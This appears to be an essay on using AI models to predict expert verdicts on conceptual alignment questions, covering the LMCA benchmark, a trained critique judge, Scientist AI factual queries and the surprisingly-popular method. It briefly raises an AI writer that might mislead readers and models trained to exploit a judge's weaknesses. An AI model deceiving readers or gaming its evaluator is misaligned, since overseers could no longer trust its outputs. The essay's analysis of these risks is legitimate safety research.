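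Alignment researchers can test more and more of their ideas in experiments, including some about deceptive AI systems and about overseeing systems more capable than people. Philosophers seldom get this kind of correction. Experiments should gradually improve alignment researchers' sense of which assumptions about AI systems are realistic, and they let outsiders see whose intuitions have held up. They help most with conceptual questions close to the experiments, such as whether a test for deception measures what its designers intended. They help least with questions about systems far more capable than any that researchers can study, because an expert whose intuitions fit today's models may not notice when those intuitions stop applying. As experiments settle the easier questions, the remaining conceptual questions will increasingly be the hard ones, as in philosophy.

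## How well AI models predict expert judgments of arguments

Even on conceptual questions, researchers can measure how closely an AI model's predictions match what experts say. The most developed test is a dataset of rated critiques that Cooper and colleagues described in 2025, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Its raters judge arguments about conceptual questions rather than answer the questions themselves, and an AI model scores well if its ratings resemble theirs.

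### Why rate arguments

Cooper and colleagues wanted to test AI models on questions that have no answer key. They claim that people can judge an argument about a philosophical question more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can judge the answer. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it has problems when utilities are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible but not the most central one, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

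The evidence for this claim is mostly informal. Philosophy textbooks focus on arguments, and people on both sides of an unsettled debate often agree on which arguments matter. This fits Carlsmith's impression that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, though alignment researchers often disagree about both.

### Seven ratings for each critique

Each item in LMCA pairs a position with a critique of it. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics, and the texts come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and AI models, among other sources. The rater gives seven numbers between 0 and 1:

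- centrality: how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: what share of the critique is true
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one point
- overall: how good it is, all things considered

The product of centrality and strength measures how much the critique should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and that person's confidence should fall from 100 to 75 percent. The overall rating starts from this product and moves up or down for insight, clarity and errors.

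Some of the rules are conventions that a good judge of arguments might not share. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They give little credit for a point so obvious that anyone holding the position must already have considered it. A critique consisting only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0, because appeals to authority don't count. A model that judged arguments well but followed other conventions would lose points.

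These ratings alone don't determine an overall judgment of the position. Suppose a position faces five critiques, and centrality times strength is 0.3 for each. A reader's confidence should fall to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, if the critiques make independent points, but only to 70 percent if they all make the same point. The reader would also have to weigh the arguments in the position's favor. So a model could predict every rating in LMCA and still be poor at forecasting which side experts would take.

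### How the raters worked

The 2026 version contains 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 of the arguments have only one rating, nearly always Emery Cooper's. Rating a short item took 5 to 15 minutes on average. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, though they could often tell when it was by an AI model.

When two raters gave very different numbers, they discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something, such as another reading of the position, could add a revised rating, and the dataset kept the original. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges. This probably caught some slips, but it may also make the models look slightly better than they are, because it would have missed any mistake that Cooper and the models both made.

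Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques at random to measure how much raters agree. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their differences in two meetings, for seven to eight hours in total, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences on each criterion, so a distance of 0 means the ratings are identical. Individual raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's eventual average before the discussion, and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since each of them contributed to the average.

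### The ceiling and the latest scores

According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the current score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that guesses at random scores about 0.

The designers had a good reason to consider measures that ignore how high or low a model's ratings are overall. In the 2025 version, the experts' average overall rating was a little above 0.3, and only a few leading models had a smaller mean squared error than a constant guess of that average. But a correlation does not detect some errors that could matter in practice. If a model's ratings were exactly half the experts', it would score 100, but a developer who read only the critiques it rated above 0.5 would not read any.

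Even a perfect judge of arguments wouldn't score 100, because human ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85. A simple assumption is that each rating equals the critique's quality plus random noise that is independent across raters. If a perfect judge's ratings correlate at 0.85 with one rater's, two raters' ratings should then correlate at 0.85², or about 0.72. An AI model that scored above 72 would therefore predict a rater's ratings better than another rater would.

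In 2025, colleagues still matched Cooper's ratings of critiques more closely than GPT-5 did. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did.

Models have improved a good deal since then. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. The rest is split equally between DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory, and a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least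 56. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

DTBench is a useful contrast because its scored questions have right answers. Epoch AI notes that a second expert independently checked every scored question, and that questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, don't count toward the score. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the scored questions correctly. Leading models can therefore answer nearly all of these decision theory questions correctly, but they still differ noticeably from experts about which arguments are good. They may be worse at judging arguments, or the experts' opinions may be a less exact standard.

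*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on nearly 14,000 comparisons between pairs of arguments. The best model's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. These correlations are hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two crowdworkers would have agreed. The models may have judged badly, or the crowdworkers may have been too inconsistent for anyone to predict.

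### Accuracy or shared taste

LMCA's raters may agree because they see the same real strengths and flaws, or because they have similar tastes. The dataset contains clear examples of both.

One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Its second is that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters were right, because the first premise is only a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The "ought" comes from the second premise, because calling all of her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. A critique that made this point scored between 0.95 and 1.

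A second position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, this oddly implies that someone born without legs is free to walk, but someone whose government removed their legs at birth isn't. Cooper gave this critique 0.35, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, even after discussing it. Cooper was the only rater for most of the dataset, so a model that rated arguments as the majority did would probably lose points on similar critiques.

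This was one of only three large disagreements left after the meetings. Raters initially disagreed mostly because they had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. A rater who changes a rating after discovering a misreading isn't giving in to the group. Cooper had also rechecked most of these ratings before seeing anyone else's, which alone reduced their distance from the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077. AI judges' ratings were available during the recheck but seemed to help little. On one critique, people who held opposite views about its conclusion ended up largely agreeing about its strength. These facts make it unlikely that the raters agreed mainly out of politeness or because they all favored the same conclusions.

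The raters may agree because they share tastes, since four of the six now work on one team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. They also observe that people tend to be convinced by thought experiments that support what they already believe.

The ceiling estimate can't detect biases that the raters share, because it treats disagreement between them as noise and everything they agree on as quality. If they all overrate a certain kind of argument, their agreement will be higher, and so will the estimated ceiling.

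A better test would include outsiders. For example, academic decision theorists and people who write about decision theory on LessWrong lean opposite ways on Newcomb's problem, so both groups could rate the same critiques of each view. If ratings agreed about as well across the groups as within them, shared taste would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement. The test would still miss any bias common to both groups.

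Some questions may have no correct answer apart from human taste. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, raises the possibility that philosophy, and ethics in particular, is partly specific to humans and not objectively correct. If so, a model that learned human taste would have learned much of what people want from it, though a handful of colleagues would still be a poor sample of that taste.

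### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes an attempt to train a model to rate critiques more like the experts do. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They then trained it to put most of its probability on digits close to the expert's rating, and tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

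The model was scored on how often it put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with mistakes counting more when the expert's ratings were further apart. The trained model did better than the original in all five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

Most of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. One test set included 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen scored 29 percent of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained version scored none of them that high. Among 42 human-written critiques with equally low ratings, the share fell from 10 percent to zero.

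The model might simply have learned to give lower ratings to writing that sounds like an AI model's. AI-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognizing the style. Alternatively, the AI-written critiques may have been unusually deceptive, since some of them entered the dataset because AI judges rated them highly or disagreed about them.

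To test the first explanation, the researchers had the model rate rewritten versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the original Qwen, and its ratings hardly changed. Mandarin translations gave a less clear result, with the trained model doing worse than the original on two of the five test sets. But training had stopped early. On one test set, extending it from three passes through the data to twelve improved the results in both languages:

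| Ranking error | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The wording of the critiques therefore can't explain all of the improvement. The model may still rely on features that rewriting doesn't change, such as whether a critique gives a concrete example, without following the argument.

The longer training used only 262 rated critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* interprets such results as a sign that models can already judge arguments better than they normally do and need only a little training to show it. That is plausible, but 262 ratings may also be enough to learn what one rater likes. Under either explanation, the trained model would match the same expert better on new critiques, so that expert's ratings can't distinguish the two. The researchers could compare the model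 with an expert whose ratings weren't used in training. If it had learned only the first expert's preferences, it should match the new expert no better than the original Qwen did.

They next propose training other models to write arguments that this judge rates highly. They expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which would leave the developer with arguments selected for the judge's approval.

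### Predicting answers

To predict experts' verdicts, a developer needs a model that can forecast their answers as well as their opinions of arguments. Fewer studies seem to test forecasts of answers, and in those studies the answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem LMCA avoids by keeping its data private. For example, a model that correctly states how many philosophers believe in free will may just be repeating a published survey.

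*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) avoided this by using a survey whose results could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers had GPT models play each physicist and philosopher of science who took part, based on details such as field and years of experience. Each persona then rated the same 30 philosophical statements from 0 to 100. A developer could simulate a panel of alignment researchers in the same way. But personas built from such details can at best capture what is typical of people with a given background. Two particle physicists with the same career on paper may disagree about whether electrons are real, and the details given to the model would not distinguish them.

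Experts' guesses about their colleagues' views are a natural standard for judging a model's forecasts, though not a very demanding one, since philosophers and alignment researchers have both misjudged what their own fields believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in language technology for their own opinions and for what they thought their field believed. It focused on controversies where social media or a few dominant voices might have given people a false picture of the field's views. Such controversies would also be a good test of a model's forecasts.

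How long the experts think before answering also matters. The research organization Ought worked with Owain Evans and others on using models to predict the judgments people reach after research and discussion (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*). The tasks, described in Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, included rough numerical estimates, political fact-checking and evaluating machine learning papers. For example, someone who reads that a city council has voted to impeach its mayor can guess at once whether this is true, but needs time to find out. Cooper's ratings also changed noticeably after a second look, so a model trained on experts' first reactions would partly learn their mistakes.

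### A perfect match with mistaken raters

An LMCA score of 85 would mean that a model predicts these raters' judgments of similar critiques about as well as the noise in their ratings allows. The model could then rate thousands of arguments that the raters have no time to read, and developers could be more confident that it would also predict the ratings of similar experts. But the score would not be evidence of how often the raters are right.

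A hypothetical panel rates 100 critiques of designs for corrigible agents. Sixty need no controversial assumption. Half of these are good and half are bad, and the panel correctly gives the good ones 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1. The other 40 rest entirely on the refuted claim that theorems prove capable agents must maximize expected utility. These deserve 0.1, but every panelist believes the claim and gives them 0.9.

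A model that copies the panel gets a perfect score of 100, but 40 of the 70 critiques it recommends are worthless, and its ratings correlate at only 0.43 with the correct ratings. Adding more raters who share the panel's assumption wouldn't expose the error, because they would all agree and the estimated ceiling would also be 100.

A second model detects that the theorems don't prove the claim and rates all 100 critiques correctly. Its correlation with the panel is also 0.43, so it scores 43, and a developer who went by the scores would discard it. This matters for proposals such as the one in Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, in which philosophers evaluate AI systems to create some that are better at philosophy than people. If the evaluation rewards only agreement with the philosophers' existing ratings, it will penalize a system wherever the system's judgment has become better than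 theirs. To avoid this, the philosophers would have to read the system's reasons and be willing to change their ratings.

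## Asking a predictor for more than the experts' answer

A forecast of what experts would say is useful even if the experts are only moderately reliable, mainly because it takes so little human time. One person would need roughly 170 hours to rate a thousand arguments at ten minutes each, which is about how long LMCA's raters took on a short item. A model could sort the arguments first, so that people read only the ones on which experts would probably disagree.

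The forecast may also be better than the judgment of whoever would otherwise decide. If experts are right 65 percent of the time and the forecast matches them 95 percent of the time, the forecast is right about 64 percent of the time. If a developer is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the forecast's, then starting from even odds, they can be about 72 percent confident when the forecast agrees with them. Developers whose employer wants to release a model also have a motive to find it safe, which a panel of outsiders may not share.

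Sometimes a developer wants to know what people think. Someone writing a safety argument for a regulator needs to predict whether the regulator's advisers would accept it, even if their verdict would be wrong. AI systems may need such forecasts too. Carlsmith thinks that people have only a poor understanding of which ways of influencing someone count as manipulation, and that advanced AI systems will constantly face unfamiliar cases. Such a system often couldn't ask people, because there would be too little time, they couldn't understand the situation, or their answer would depend on how it was explained. A forecast of what people would say if they understood could then be the best guide available.

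A developer who wants to know whether a safety argument is sound cares about the experts' opinion only as evidence. A predictor that forecasts this opinion could also answer other questions, and those answers might be better evidence.

### Asking whether the claim is true

The most direct alternative is a factual query for the probability that X is true, rather than the probability that experts would endorse it. In the Scientist AI, a causal model connects these two probabilities. Most of the system's data are records of what people said. When a record shows that an author asserted X, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might have caused the assertion, such as that the author had read a certain book or stood to gain from X. Bengio and colleagues require the proposals to always include "X is true". The Predictor assigns a probability to each proposal, and training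 adjusts these probabilities so that together they explain the records.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play a large part in the best explanations, because one fact can explain many assertions. If a compound has a certain property, that explains why people in different countries report the property in different languages. Without that fact, the system would need a separate explanation for each report. The records of these assertions also include their sources and dates, so the system can learn which sources to believe. It should assign probabilities to competing theories according to how well they fit what people have directly observed, so it needn't accept a scientific consensus.

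A factual query can therefore get a better answer than the experts would give. Until 2023 many alignment writers said theorems prove that capable agents must maximize expected utility, so an accurate forecast of their verdict would have been "yes". Asked whether the claim was true, a system with the theorems in its data could have given this mistaken claim a low probability.

The chemists' reports ultimately come from measurements, but for many conceptual claims the data contain only assertions. Suppose people have answered a hundred yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody has checked, and each person's answer is right with probability 0.8. Now suppose instead that the true answers are all reversed, and each person's answer is right with probability 0.2. Any given set of answers is equally likely in both cases. So if those answers are the only data, the system can choose between the two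 cases only by relying on its initial assumptions, however many people have answered.

In practice the assumptions would be less extreme, but they could still determine much of the result. Suppose the system starts at 50 percent on X and is then told that the experts accept X, and its assumptions allow two explanations. One is that the experts judged X on its merits, so they would accept it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The other is that X sounds convincing whether or not it is true, so they would accept it with probability 0.9 either way.

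| Initial probability that the experts judge on the merits | Resulting probability that X is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 52% |

The system could set the first column based on how often the same people have been right about testable claims. That assumes their skill carries over to conceptual questions, which it may not.

A second difficulty is that X may not be something that can be true. "Red is the best color" has the form of a claim but expresses a preference, so the Scientist AI's data would contain only the fact that someone said it. The same goes for contested moral claims, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will converge to the truth on them. They acknowledge that even on other claims, a Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly could be wrong if the data were insufficient or the prior was bad. They also leave it to experiments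 to test their assumption that factual queries will keep their intended meaning where the data contain few or no direct observations.

An ambiguous question is supposed to produce an uncertain prediction. If a developer asks whether a good definition of corrigibility lets an agent encourage its own shutdown and gets an answer of 50 percent, the arguments might be evenly balanced, the data might be too thin, or "good" might have several meanings. Asking about consequences would usually be better, for instance whether an agent that meets the definition would still shut down on request after a specified kind of further training. That question has a definite answer, though someone still has to decide how much the answer matters.

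Bengio and colleagues suggest testing such a system by comparing its answers to factual queries with its answers about what people would say on the same subject. If the answers were nearly identical on every conceptual claim, the factual queries would probably add nothing. Large differences would at least show where to look for a mistake by the system or the experts.

### Giving the experts more time

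Experts might do better with more time, so a developer could ask the predictor what they would conclude after fifty more years of research. In 2012, Christiano suggested an extreme version of this idea, in which an AI system is given a goal defined by what a person would decide after thinking for an enormously long time under ideal conditions. The person never does the thinking, so the system has to estimate the result.

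Hubinger and colleagues describe how to get something similar from a predictor. They treat a language model as forecasting what a set of cameras would record, where a "camera" is any process that turns events into data. A developer could condition the model on a recording of a researcher starting a project, then ask what the camera over the researcher's desk would show a year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher would have thought in the meantime. The forecast could contain discoveries that no living expert has made, but only if the model can make them.

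The developer can specify only what the cameras recorded, so they can specify that a document describing successful research exists, but not that the research succeeded. The model then infers how such a document most likely came about, and the inference can be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine telling a model that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that had little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that had information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. Similarly, a model given the first page of a report from 2076 announcing that alignment researchers agree might infer that the report was fiction, or that an AI system had written it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the AI case especially dangerous, because the model would be predicting the words of a system that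 might be trying to mislead its readers.

Even a forecast that avoided these problems would be hard to evaluate. Suppose that long reflection would raise the experts' reliability from 60 to 75 percent. A forecast of today's verdict that matches it 95 percent of the time is right 59 percent of the time. A forecast of the later verdict would only have to match it more than 68 percent of the time to be more accurate than that. But nobody could check whether it does, because the fifty years of research never happen. The developer could only test shorter periods, by forecasting how a panel's answers will change after a day, a month and a year of work and seeing how quickly the forecasts get worse.

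Reflection might not help either. Asking philosophers to reflect didn't make them less sensitive to the order in which they saw two cases, and eight weeks of debate about AI risk changed hardly anyone's views. People who have defended a definition for twenty years have had time to prepare an answer to every objection, whether or not the objection is correct.

A community can also settle firmly on an answer for no good reason, as a standard model in probability theory shows. An urn contains one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of white balls always settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending mostly on the first few draws. A field would behave like this if each newcomer adopted a position with a probability equal to its current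 popularity. Fifty years would be long enough for opinion to stabilize, but its stability would not be evidence that it was true. Real researchers also respond to arguments, so this is a worst case.

People who reason carefully may still reach different conclusions. Carlsmith describes how philosophers revise their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. There is often more than one way to make them fit, and he thinks people might extend even shared values differently. A developer could therefore ask for several forecasts, each of what a panel drawn from a single camp would conclude after reflection. If panels that start far apart would end up agreeing, their agreement is much better evidence than one panel's verdict, though they could still share an error that all of them started with. If the panels would still disagree, there is no single verdict to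 predict.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Experts know something about their colleagues as well as about the question, and a developer can use both. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60 percent of respondents answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but respondents predict on average that 75 percent will. "Yes" has a majority but fewer votes than predicted, so the method correctly chooses "no" (the capital is Harrisburg).

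To see why it works, imagine two worlds. In the actual one, 60 percent of people say yes. In the other, Philadelphia really is the capital and 90 percent say yes. People know both figures but don't know which world they are in. Someone who thought the two equally likely would expect 75 percent to say yes, but each person's own answer is also evidence about which world they are in. By Bayes' rule, someone who says yes should give the second world a 60 percent probability and expect 78 percent of people to say yes, while someone who says no should give it only 20 percent and expect 66 percent to say yes.

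| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 73% | 77% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The predictions always fall between the two worlds' figures, so in either world the true answer gets more votes than people expect. Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for these predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes, with the same levels of confidence on each side, although the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

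They tested the method on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21 percent fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48 percent, and smaller for general knowledge, at 14 percent. On most general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, which makes the method unlikely to overrule the majority.

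The results for art show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so people guess that an unfamiliar work is cheap. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10 percent of the time, because each professional had relied on the same background knowledge. The method corrected for this by requiring only about 25 percent of the votes for a high price. Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake if they all started from the same picture of advanced AI and only a few had noticed why it doesn't fit a particular case.

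Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method on claims that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But they tested it only on questions with known answers, and they warn that it finds only the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so misleading evidence produces a misleading result.

The method also needs some people to be better informed than the rest. Prelec, quoted in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, describes a crowd in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, tried the method where it isn't clear that such a group exists. They asked people each week who would win the upcoming American football games, and used the answers of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.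 They first reported that the method correctly predicted 174 of 256 games, slightly more than a majority vote. Their corrigendum fixed a coding error and reduced this to 170, slightly fewer than the majority vote's 172.5 (a tied vote counts as half). In one game, 22 percent of participants picked the Cleveland Browns, more than the 20 percent that participants had expected, so the method picked the Browns, who lost.

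A minority can also be larger than expected without knowing anything special. Suppose 2 percent of people say the Earth is flat and expect 5 percent to agree, while everyone else expects 0.5 percent to say so. The average prediction is about 0.6 percent, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the Earth is flat. The proof that the method works excludes such cases by assuming that everyone knows how the vote would go in each possible world. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, note that the method works only for a narrow set of ways information can be spread among people.

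This is a serious problem for alignment, because researchers have misjudged what their colleagues believe. A small camp that other researchers tend to forget about would win every vote in which it took the minority side. People who understood the method could also cheat by predicting very little support for the answer they favor.

A developer who used an AI system in place of a panel would need it to predict both how experts would vote and how they would expect one another to vote. Using AI models as the panel doesn't look promising either, because *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did no better than a majority vote when the respondents were language models. With a real panel, however, asking experts to predict one another's votes takes only a few extra seconds. The result is most useful as a warning to ask the minority what they know when the surprisingly popular answer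 differs from the majority's.

### Reasons that people can check

A developer can also ask the predictor which objections the experts would raise and which step of the argument the dissenters would reject. Unlike answers to the other queries, these can be useful even if the forecast is wrong. If the predictor says that experts would object to a definition with a certain counterexample, but none of them would have thought of it, the counterexample may still be good. People can examine it without knowing how reliable the experts or the predictor are.

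Asking for reasons also avoids a problem with combining verdicts. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that reasonable ways of combining people's judgments can produce inconsistent results. For example, three experts might judge a safety argument that is sound only if both of its premises are true:

| | First premise true? | Second premise true? | Argument sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
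| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the argument. A perfectly accurate forecast of the majority's verdicts would support the argument if the developer asked about the premises, and count against it if the developer asked about the whole argument. Only the experts' individual reasons show that two of them each see a different flaw. The developer can then investigate the two flaws separately.

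Conditional questions can show what an agreement depends on. Suppose a system forecasts that 80 percent of a panel would endorse a safety argument, but that only 30 percent would if they first read a particular criticism of one premise. Most of the agreement then depends on that premise, so people should check it first. The developer can test such a forecast by having half of a real panel read the criticism.

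The Scientist AI can also explain its answers. Along with a probability, it can return the statements the Explainer proposed, and a user can ask how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalize a plausible explanation that didn't really support the answer, because its probabilities wouldn't be consistent with one another. They concede that the system might also rely on internal knowledge it can't put into words.

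Reasons are useful only to the extent that people can evaluate them. It helps that the Scientist AI's training doesn't reward it for winning people's approval. But a developer who asked for a thousand versions of an argument and kept the most convincing one would still be selecting for persuasiveness. It would be safer to ask for the best objections to the argument as well, and to have different people evaluate the two sides.

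Even so, reasons are probably the most useful addition to a plain verdict on conceptual questions, but they take time to read. A developer who needs a thousand verdicts within a week can't read a thousand sets of objections, and would have to choose which verdicts matter most.

### Scoring old questions that now have answers

We could choose among these queries more easily if we had a record of how well each had worked. When the only obstacle is that the data arrive too late, Carlsmith suggests grading older or shorter-range forecasts, and checking safety arguments for systems where a mistake would do less harm.

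A developer could score a predictor this way by training it only on records from before a certain date, say the end of 2020, and then asking it about claims that were conceptual at the time and have since become testable. Without the cutoff, its training data might include the answers. The Scientist AI already dates its records of what people said, which would make it easier to separate them, though a separate training run for each cutoff would be expensive. The experts' opinions would also have to come from sources with known dates, to rule out hindsight.

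The developer could then compare different queries on the same claims. Suppose the answers to factual queries differ from the experts' verdicts on 20 of 100 claims. If the factual answers are right on 15 of those 20, they are 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the verdicts. If neither source were better, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4 percent of the time. The other 80 claims don't show which source is better, because both gave the same answer.

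A developer could use the same claims to calculate the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires. If 60 of the 100 claims turned out true, and the experts had accepted 48 of those and 20 of the 40 false ones, they would have accepted 80 percent of the true claims and 50 percent of the false ones. The ratio would be 1.6, so learning that the experts accepted a claim would raise the developer's confidence in it from 50 to 62 percent. By this measure, such experts track the truth only weakly. The developer could calculate the same ratio for a predictor's factual answers or for surprisingly popular answers.

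Applying the result to open questions assumes that they resemble the settled ones, which were probably easier. The developer could partly check this by sorting the settled claims by how long they took to settle. If experts had been right about 80 percent of the claims settled within two years but only 60 percent of those that took ten, it would be unwise to expect even 60 percent on questions that are still open.

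Alignment currently has too few settled claims for any of this to work well, though the number should grow as more ideas become testable. Some questions, especially in ethics, may never be settled. People can observe that a consensus has formed on an ethical question, but as Carlsmith notes, this doesn't establish that the consensus is right. Scoring a predictor against that consensus would only measure how well the predictor anticipates opinion.
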